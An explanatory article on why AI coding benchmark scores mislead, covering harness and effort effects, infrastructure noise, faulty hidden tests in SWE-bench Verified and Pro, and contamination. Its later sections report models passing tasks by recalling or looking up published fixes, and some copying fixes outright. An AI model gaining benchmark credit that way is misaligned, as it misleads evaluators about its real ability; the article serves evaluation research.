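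The setup matters much less when a model only answers questions. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they vary when the settings stay the same. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

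Agentic runs are more sensitive to their setup because each step builds on the ones before, so a search that returns too little or a test suite that runs out of memory changes the rest of the run. A coding score therefore reflects the whole system, including the harness, the effort setting, the machine that runs the code and the service that delivers the model's replies.

### What the harness changes

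A harness does three things besides supplying the tools, and each can change a score. It gives the model standing instructions, controls what happens when the history gets too long, and limits time and turns (a turn is one exchange between model and harness).

Added instructions can affect a model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, where a solution fails if it changes files outside the task, even if the change is correct. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes lost credit this way, for example by adding a comment to a neighboring file, and that an instruction to be brief reduced such edits. It left the instruction out of its reported runs to keep to the official evaluation. OpenAI did add a message when it tested GPT-6 Astra, telling the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files, and that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% and Fable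 5.1 at 50.9%.

OpenAI disclosed the message, which resembles one in its Codex product, and says it didn't optimize the wording for the benchmark. A Codex user would get similar help, so the 53.3% is a fair score for the product. The 2.4-point lead is poor evidence about the models, because only one of them received the message. Cognition's October comparison lists the same 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1, so that table may include the same advantage.

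The same instruction can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort with "caveman mode", a popular prompt that makes a model write tersely. On a task to speed up some code, 50 runs with the prompt gave slightly faster code on average, and the cost fell from $24.21 to $17.97. The prompt probably made the results worse on a second speed-up task and on a task to write a program that plays the card game Lost Cities.

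Better tools alone have produced large gains. Marie describes how SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points with no change to the model.

Long runs also depend on how the harness handles context. When a run produces more text than the model can take in at once, many harnesses have the model summarize its work so far, which is called compaction. Each summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI introduced another method in Codex alongside GPT-6 Astra, in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier text. At launch, users had to turn on this experimental option, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. "GPT-6 Astra in Codex" can therefore mean two systems, depending on the date and the settings.

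Turn limits can cut off a model that is still making progress. On OpenAI's benchmark of 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns. At similar settings, it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI reported the 5.5% beside GPT-6 Astra's 39.0% and explained the limit in a footnote. Astra's score is about seven times the lower Sol score, but only about 3.4 times the higher one.

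### One harness for all, or each vendor's own

Evaluators can run every model in the same harness or test each one in its maker's product. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, runs every model on its public board in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. Other rankings score a model and a product together. For example, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code leads the ranking in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) with 38.8%. Epoch AI thinks a standard harness is usually good enough for comparing models, but that measuring what the best systems can do requires the leading products. It also warns that customizing the harness for each model encourages evaluators to tune the setup until the score rises.

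A common harness may still suit some models better than others. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own harness, Muse Code, so that the two would work best as a pair, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. For the next version, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes training across many harnesses so that the model would cope with unfamiliar ones. If that worked, part of the newer model's gain in mini-SWE-agent comes from adapting better to someone else's tools rather than from programming better, though adapting better is still useful to customers who build their own agents.

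Suppose model A scores 60% in a common harness and 70% in its own maker's product, while model B scores 62% in the common harness and 66% in its own maker's product. B leads in the common harness and A leads when each model runs in its maker's product, yet both rankings are correct. Only testing every model in every harness would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* scores each combination of agent, model and settings separately, but its harness comparison is still marked "coming soon". For the leading models, most published evidence comes from testing one model in several harnesses or many models in one harness.

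Until such a grid exists, the better ranking is the one whose harness is closest to the reader's own. A company that uses Claude Code, for example, learns little from Claude's score in mini-SWE-agent.

### When more effort helps and when it hurts

More reasoning effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench, in the harness that its customers use. Anthropic's system card reproduces these results for version 3.2.0:

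| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 73.4% | a little over half of Fable 5's at max |
| Fable 5, max | 70.5% | not stated |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% | slightly below Fable 5.1's at max |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 68.0% | $3.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.4 points higher at max effort than at medium. It led Opus 5 by 3.4 points when both ran at max, so a table with Fable 5.1 at medium and Opus 5 at max would put Opus 5 ahead by 2 points.

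Meta's table compares Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort with Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh, with DeepSWE scores of 75.4% and 55.0%. The 20.4-point rise combines the effects of a new model and a higher effort setting, which is easy to overlook because both settings sound like the top one. Max was a new setting, so each model may well have run at the highest one it had, and the comparison is reasonable as a claim about the best Meta could offer before and after the release. But a customer who stays on xhigh can't tell how much of the rise to expect.

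Comparing models at settings with the same name wouldn't fully solve the problem, because each lab decides how much computing "high" stands for. On the DeepSWE board of June 2026, as reproduced in entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, GPT-5.5 scored 70% at xhigh, Opus 4.7 54% at max, Sonnet 4.6 32% at high and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28% at medium. Every model used the same harness, but the board didn't show how much of Gemini's deficit came from its medium setting. Cost and running time are easier to compare across labs because they don't depend on what the settings are called. On CursorBench, for example, Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at about two thirds of the price.

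More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode 1.1, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 50.9%. At higher settings it passed more of the correctness criteria but also made more of the unrequested edits that the grading penalizes. The older Fable 5 kept to the request better, and its score rose with effort up to xhigh, where it reached 53.5%. Fable 5.1 ranked slightly ahead of Fable 5 at low and medium effort, but behind it from high upward.

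This may be specific to FrontierCode's strict rule about scope, but there are other cases. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, Fable 5 performed best at high effort rather than max, according to a correction Anthropic made to the model's system card two days after publishing it in June 2026.

Luu found that the effect of raising the effort setting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models varied across the two speed-up tasks and the card game. With more effort, the Luna variant got steadily worse on the first speed-up task, mostly worse on the second, and steadily better on the card game. Sol did worse at max than at xhigh on the first speed-up task and the card game. Another setting, ultra, beat max on all three tasks and cost less on two of them.

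These tests are very small. Luu spent about 15 seconds describing each task to an agent, and warns readers not to make too much of the results. On the first speed-up task, the standard deviation between runs of GPT-5.5 at xhigh was 0.075, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst averages among the earlier GPT models and settings (1.055 and 0.986). Sol's drop from xhigh to max could therefore be chance, though Luna's steady decline across all its settings is harder to explain that way.

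OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", much as Cognition does on FrontierCode. This doesn't penalize a model that scores highest at medium effort, but readers also need to know which setting produced the score. Taking the maximum also biases the score upward somewhat, as publishing the best of several runs does. A chart of score against cost, with a point for every effort setting, is more informative than the maximum or the score at a single fixed setting.

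### The machine and the connection

The tests and programs that a model runs need memory and processor time, so a good approach can fail if the machine has too little of either. The best evidence for this is a February 2026 experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated temporary overuse.

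Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The published results cover three of these points:

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
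| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Chance alone would produce a score difference at least that large about 40% of the time.

Beyond that point, the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Preventing those errors can explain at most 1.6 points of the gain. The rest must come from runs that would not have crashed but did better with more resources, for example because the agent could install large libraries or run tests that need a lot of memory. The 6-point difference between the tightest and loosest resource limits was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

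A task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, shows how memory limits can favor one language model over another. Some models first install the usual Python data-science libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and succeed on the small machine. Giving every model the same machine removes the most obvious unfairness, but the size of that machine still affects which approach succeeds.

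Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. It hasn't tested other labs' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, probably because fixing a bug in a Python library needs less computing than many Terminal-Bench tasks do. With ten runs on each of 227 tasks, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly in busy hours, but they didn't measure this.

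Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container is killed, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This threshold is a minimum because the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, which is larger than 3 points on benchmarks of around 100 tasks.

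Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably less sensitive, so the 6-point figure may not apply to it. According to Anthropic, the benchmark's makers lengthened the time limits and gave some tasks more memory and processing power, which also reduced the differences between harnesses.

Faulty environments can also reduce the number of tasks a model is tested on. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, its score is 70.0%. On all 500 tasks, it could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

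The service used to reach a model can also distort its score, especially for open-weight models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when busy, returned empty replies or cut answers off early. In one case, the effort setting didn't reach Amazon's service through OpenRouter, an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts also served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Low scores for an open-weight model in its first week may therefore be due more to the hosts than to the model.

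The programming interface also affects scores, even when the lab hosts the model itself. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer.

### The launch tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first days of September 2026, and all four published scores on DeepSWE 1.1. Taken at face value, the scores put Meta first and Anthropic last:

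| Model | Score | Effort | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | max | mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | the best of all settings, not named | not named |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | high on the public board | mini-SWE-agent on the public board |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | max | not named |

Meta disclosed the most about its own run. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports, citing Meta's methodology document, that Meta ran its own model and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public board. The board uses the same harness Meta used, so this is the closest comparison of the group. Meta gave no margin of error, and its model wasn't on the board two days after the launch.

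Meta's table lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, which look like the board's rounded percentages with a zero added. OpenAI's table lists the same models at 73.7% and 72.7%. Muse Spark's lead over Opus 5 is therefore between 1.4 and 1.7 points, which is fewer than two of the benchmark's 113 tasks.

Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% at its max setting, which customers couldn't use because Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* compares that result with Artificial Analysis's test of the xhigh setting, which was on sale. At xhigh, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at max and 5 points behind Fable 5.1.

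OpenAI's table combines scores from different sources. Its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's own figure, while most of the other rivals' scores are consistent with the public leaderboard. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, and says the results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT.

The top three scores can't be ranked. They lie within 1.7 points of each other, and with 113 tasks run four times each, a gap would have to be about 7 points to be significant even if the setups were identical.

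Fable 5.1's deficit of 6 to 8 points on DeepSWE needs an explanation, especially since Opus 5, also from Anthropic, did better. Anthropic averaged five runs at max effort, while OpenAI reported its best result at any effort. Fable 5.1 peaked at medium effort on FrontierCode, so it might also have scored higher on DeepSWE at a lower setting, though Anthropic hasn't published that result. Anthropic attributes the deficit to the model writing more thorough code than the hidden tests allowed for. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the opposite order on Epoch AI's index of several software benchmarks, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. The DeepSWE result is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse at programming than GPT-6 Astra.

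Terminal-Bench better illustrates how disclosure can help readers check scores. This comparison excludes Muse Spark because Meta used version 2.1, while the other three labs used 4.0. For 4.0, Anthropic named its harness (Claude Code in a stripped-down mode), the effort setting (max) and the number of runs. Its scores for older models can be checked against the public leaderboard, which also used Claude Code. Anthropic reported 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the leaderboard. Separate teams can therefore get similar results when they use the same harness. Marie found Anthropic's 42.0% for Fable 5 in OpenAI's launch table, but OpenAI's page now has the leaderboard's 44.5%.

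On this benchmark GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, far ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safety filters, and it scored 60.9%. The 5.1-point gap between the two versions is about twice the standard error of the difference, so Fable probably fails some tasks because of its filters. Fable 5's filters had already kept several independent organizations from testing that model fully, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Fable's 55.8% is still the right figure for most customers, because Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos.

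## Do the tests accept correct code and reject incorrect code?

Scores can be misleading even when two labs use the same harness, effort setting and machine, because the hidden tests may grade fixes incorrectly. Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro to check a fix they already had. A benchmark needs tests that accept every working fix and reject every faulty one, which are much harder to write.

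Inside a software project, the difference between passing the tests and being correct rarely matters, because a maintainer also reads the code before merging it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that developers often settle the details in long discussions, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match. The model doesn't see those discussions, and on most benchmarks nobody reads its patch.

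### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorts the faults it found into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require a detail of the implementation that the prompt leaves open. One task from the code checker Pylint asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer happened to add and the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before a single test has run.
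- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests check and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the prompt describes only one. Models often fix that bug correctly and fail the tests for the other two.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. A task from the forum software NodeBB asks that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address.
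- A misleading prompt points the model toward the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developer had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests expect the mistaken result, so a model that follows the prompt fails.

The NodeBB and flipt examples come from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong. Low-coverage tests let incorrect code pass, while the other three faults mostly make correct code fail.

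The categories can be hard to tell apart. The Pylint task would be fair if the prompt named `get_annotation`, so the prompt could be as much at fault as the test. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each prompt to try to solve this problem. The LessWrong audit found that these lists often include far more than the tests check, so a model can ignore some requirements and still pass.

### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty?

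OpenAI published its first audit in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behavior missing from the prompt, and 7 had other problems.

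The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample of failures, which will contain an unusually large number of tests that reject correct code, because such tests make models fail. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Some of those may have tests that are too strict but accept o3's fix. The sample would also have missed most tasks with low-coverage tests, since models rarely fail tasks that are too easy to pass.

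Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common overly strict tests are across the full set. They gave each task's prompt and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

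The two models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. Faulty tests are therefore concentrated among the tasks that models fail, which is why OpenAI's sample had such a high rate. The 23% is probably the better figure for the whole benchmark, but the known cases used to check the method were fairly clear, so its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

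### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The LessWrong audit appeared the next day and called Pro "much, much worse". Five months later, OpenAI published its own audit of Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter analyzed the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. OpenAI's headline figure is about 30%.

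The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Without these tasks, the two reviews found similar numbers of tasks with faults that mainly cause correct code to be rejected. The engineers found about 180 and the agent-assisted review about 170, or 25% and 23% of the benchmark.

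Datacurve had published its own audit in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from its own DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

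| Audit of Pro | Tasks examined | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, February 2026 | 100 at random | the author, with Claude | weak tests were the most common fault |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | 30 at random | a language model, reading patches | 24% of correct patches rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 flagged out of 731 | agents and a researcher | 200 tasks broken |
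| OpenAI, July 2026 | the same 286 | five engineers per task | 249 tasks broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | all 731 | two language models | 258 tasks with overly strict tests |

OpenAI counted faulty tasks and Datacurve counted wrongly graded patches, so their percentages measure different things. A task with an overly strict test may still accept most correct patches if models tend to make the same choice as the original developer. Datacurve's random sample avoids the bias of starting from suspicious tasks, but it contains only 30 tasks. If a quarter of Pro's tasks were faulty, the share in a sample that small could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The audit also relies on a language model to judge what counts as correct, and Datacurve was comparing a competing benchmark with its own.

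OpenAI's audit probably undercounts weak tests because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests produce few failures. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests directly by writing stronger ones. On 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points.

OpenAI competes with the labs whose models it was ranking on these benchmarks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI published the Pro audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, its GPT-5.5 had been 21 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on Pro. The selection of tasks for the Verified audit may also have unintentionally favored OpenAI, because the sample left out tests that rejected good code from Claude but accepted o3's. Still, people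 who don't sell models had reached similar conclusions about Pro before OpenAI did. One reader of the LessWrong post checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro, though its reason was that some models were copying the published fixes.

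Scale AI, which made Pro, doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. The LessWrong reader reported the problems in Pro's repository and got no answer. Verified's makers don't seem to have answered OpenAI directly either. In June 2026, four months after the first audit, SWE-bench's website still described Verified as a set "for reliable evaluation".

### What faulty tests do to a score

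Suppose a share *q* of a model's patches is correct. The tests wrongly reject a share *a* of the correct patches and wrongly accept a share *b* of the incorrect ones. The model's score is then

score = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *q*(1 − *a* − *b*)

With Datacurve's error rates for Pro, a model that really solves a share *q* of the tasks would score 8.5% plus 0.675 times *q*. A model that solved every task would score 76%, and one that solved none would score 8.5%. The two errors cancel at 26%, so Pro's scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. This matters more now that the leading models are far above 26%. With DeepSWE's error rates, a model that solved every task would score 98.9%.

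If *a* and *b* are the same for every model, the order stays the same but the gaps shrink. Suppose model A really solves 70% of the tasks and model B solves 65%. On Pro they would score 55.8% and 52.4%, so A's lead would shrink from 5 points to 3.4. The order can change only if *a* or *b* differs between models. If the tests rejected 30% of A's correct patches but still 24% of B's, A would score 51.6% and rank below B.

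The tests could reject correct code from some models more often than from others. One model may tend to choose the same names and error messages as the projects' developers, while another changes more code than necessary. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Fable 5.1's low score on DeepSWE 1.1, saying that its code was too thorough for the hidden tests. This would explain the whole deficit only if the tests rejected about a tenth of Fable's correct patches. Datacurve found a rate of about 1% for the models it tested in May, so Fable would have to be very unusual.

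### Rescored leaderboards

The best evidence on whether faults affect agents equally comes from correcting the tests and regrading old patches. Yu's earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests to Verified and repaired the software that reads the test results. It found 169 patches that had wrongly counted as passes. Regrading them changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard, and the top two agents fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

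In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. The model then wrote plausible but incorrect fixes, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 submissions that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place.

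One of their examples is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The original test uses only a text password, and 25 patches that pass it would crash if the password were stored as a number. This is a real bug, but the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some engineers might call the new test too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where their new tests were tied too closely to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the final scores.

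Earlier studies found fewer wrong patches that passed the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that put the share at 7.8% on average for three systems on Verified, and another that found 12.75% among the patches of an older agent. The figures differ because the studies used different agents and different standards. Some of the errors are in code that the original developer had no reason to test. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behavior.

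Aggarwal and Hu fixed tests that rejected correct code. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks as little as possible. The new tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, and 61% passed. In one Django task, a login form was supposed to limit usernames to 255 characters. The original test required the program to store the limit as a number. Many patches stored it as text, which produces the same web page, and 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed the loosened test.

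Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. After this, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. When they let the model leave those tests alone, it changed none of them. The same model was one of the two judges, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Some of the new tests were too loose. For example, the revised test for a Pylint task about where the program stores its data would accept a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use.

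If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds, but the gains still suggest that Verified's tests reject a good deal of correct code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead assumes in its main analysis that a maintainer would reject every patch that fails the tests.

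The two corrections change the scores by fairly similar amounts in opposite directions, so a score of 75% on Verified may have been more accurate than either study alone suggests, although the tests graded many individual patches wrongly. The net effect is uncertain because some patches that pass the loosened tests might fail the stronger ones.

All of the top 30 submissions changed rank under the stronger tests, and 28 did under the looser ones. But their original scores were only 8.6 points apart, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a new set of tasks would also have changed many of the ranks. The overall order stayed fairly similar. The correlation between old and new ranks, where 1 means no change and 0 means no relationship, was 0.82 for the stronger tests and works out at about 0.87 for the looser ones.

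Faults in the tests don't affect every agent equally. Submissions from the companies EPAM and Atlassian had each solved 384 tasks, but with the loosened tests Atlassian's reached 438 and EPAM's 422. The two corrections can also move the same agent in opposite directions. TRAE, running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first to fifth with stronger tests and, on a later version of the leaderboard, rose from third to first with looser ones. Correcting only one kind of error can therefore make the ranking worse.

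All of these submissions date from February 2026 or earlier, so they don't show how the current leaders would move. On Pro, broken tasks are less likely to account for a larger lead. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points, or about 156 tasks. Removing the 200 tasks from the agent-assisted review would erase that lead only if Fable 5 had passed at least 156 more of them than GPT-5.5 did. That is very unlikely, so broken tasks don't explain why GPT-5.5 was behind. A 3-point lead is only 22 tasks, and a difference of that size on the broken tasks alone would be unsurprising.

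OpenAI could replace this estimate with an actual count. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish a second score for any part of a benchmark known to be cleaner than the rest. This would take almost no extra work, since it requires no new runs. Another option is to repair the tasks. According to Aggarwal and Hu, a project called SWE-Bench Pro Verified has revised 102 of Pro's tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

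### Scores above the honest maximum

By September 2026, the top score on Verified was 97%, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. On Pro, the best score had reached 80.3% by July. About 170 to 180 of its tasks have faults that mainly make the tests reject correct code, and if those tasks were impossible, the maximum would be 75% to 77%.

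Most of these tasks are therefore not strictly impossible. A model can sometimes infer the missing detail from the surrounding code or happen to make the same choice as the original developer. The two judges flagged four tasks with known good results because the tests required details such as an exact error message or the order of a list, yet nearly all the top agents passed them. Guessing the name of a new function or parameter is much harder. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the prompt. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

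## Did the model work out the fix or find it?

GPT-5.2 probably got `edit_only` from Django's release notes in its training data. An agent with internet access could instead have looked the parameter up during the run. Either way, the model passes a test that an engineer working only from the issue would almost certainly fail.

Contamination means that benchmark tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. Answer retrieval means that the model finds the published fix during the run, on the web or in files that came with the task. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent can retrieve the answer even when the task is newer than the model. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the model memorized in training.

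Both raise a score in the same way. Suppose a model can work out a share *q* of the tasks, and gets the answer to a share *r* of the others from memory or from the web. Its score is then

score = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

As with faulty tests, the ranking can change only if models differ in how often they have the answers. A model that can work out 60% of the tasks and has the answers to 5% of the rest scores 62%. A weaker model that can work out 57% but has the answers to 15% of the rest scores over 63%.

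### What models remember from training

In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test other models for contamination on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and could change its approach after each response. A judge model rated how much new information the tested model had produced. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

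All three models reproduced something:

- Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, recited details of the description and the fix for a Django bug that let usernames end in a line break. It even had the line numbers right.
- GPT-5.2, given an ID and part of the description, named the file and function of another Django fix and wrote the exact condition that the developer had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the affected lines along with the comment above them.

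These examples vary in strength. Opus quoted lines that the fix deleted, which every agent can read in the old code during the run. The hint to GPT-5.2 described the bug, and a programmer who knew Django well might have written the same condition. Gemini's answer is hard to explain unless the task or its fix was in the training data.

OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the probes don't show how many points contamination adds to any model's score. They also can't be used to rank the labs, because OpenAI chose models that answer without long reasoning and acknowledges that the three probably differ in ability. OpenAI still concludes that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, which is plausible, but gives no figure for the effect.

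Ganhotra cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. The gap in performance between the problems most and least similar to the training data ranged from 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because problems that resemble a lot of existing code are probably also easier.

When OpenAI probed models for contamination, the signs were rarer and milder on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix on Pro. But by April the labs were attaching warnings to their Pro scores too. The coding table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 64.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, with an asterisk on the row. The note, as Ganhotra quotes it, reads "labs have noted evidence of memorization."

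Anthropic noted in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 scores that its screens had flagged some of the problems as possibly memorized, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held up without them. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still reported 64.3% and didn't name the flagged problems. The objection is fair, because the footnote supports the comparison between two Claude models but doesn't help a reader compare Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5. That comparison would require removing the same problems from both scores.

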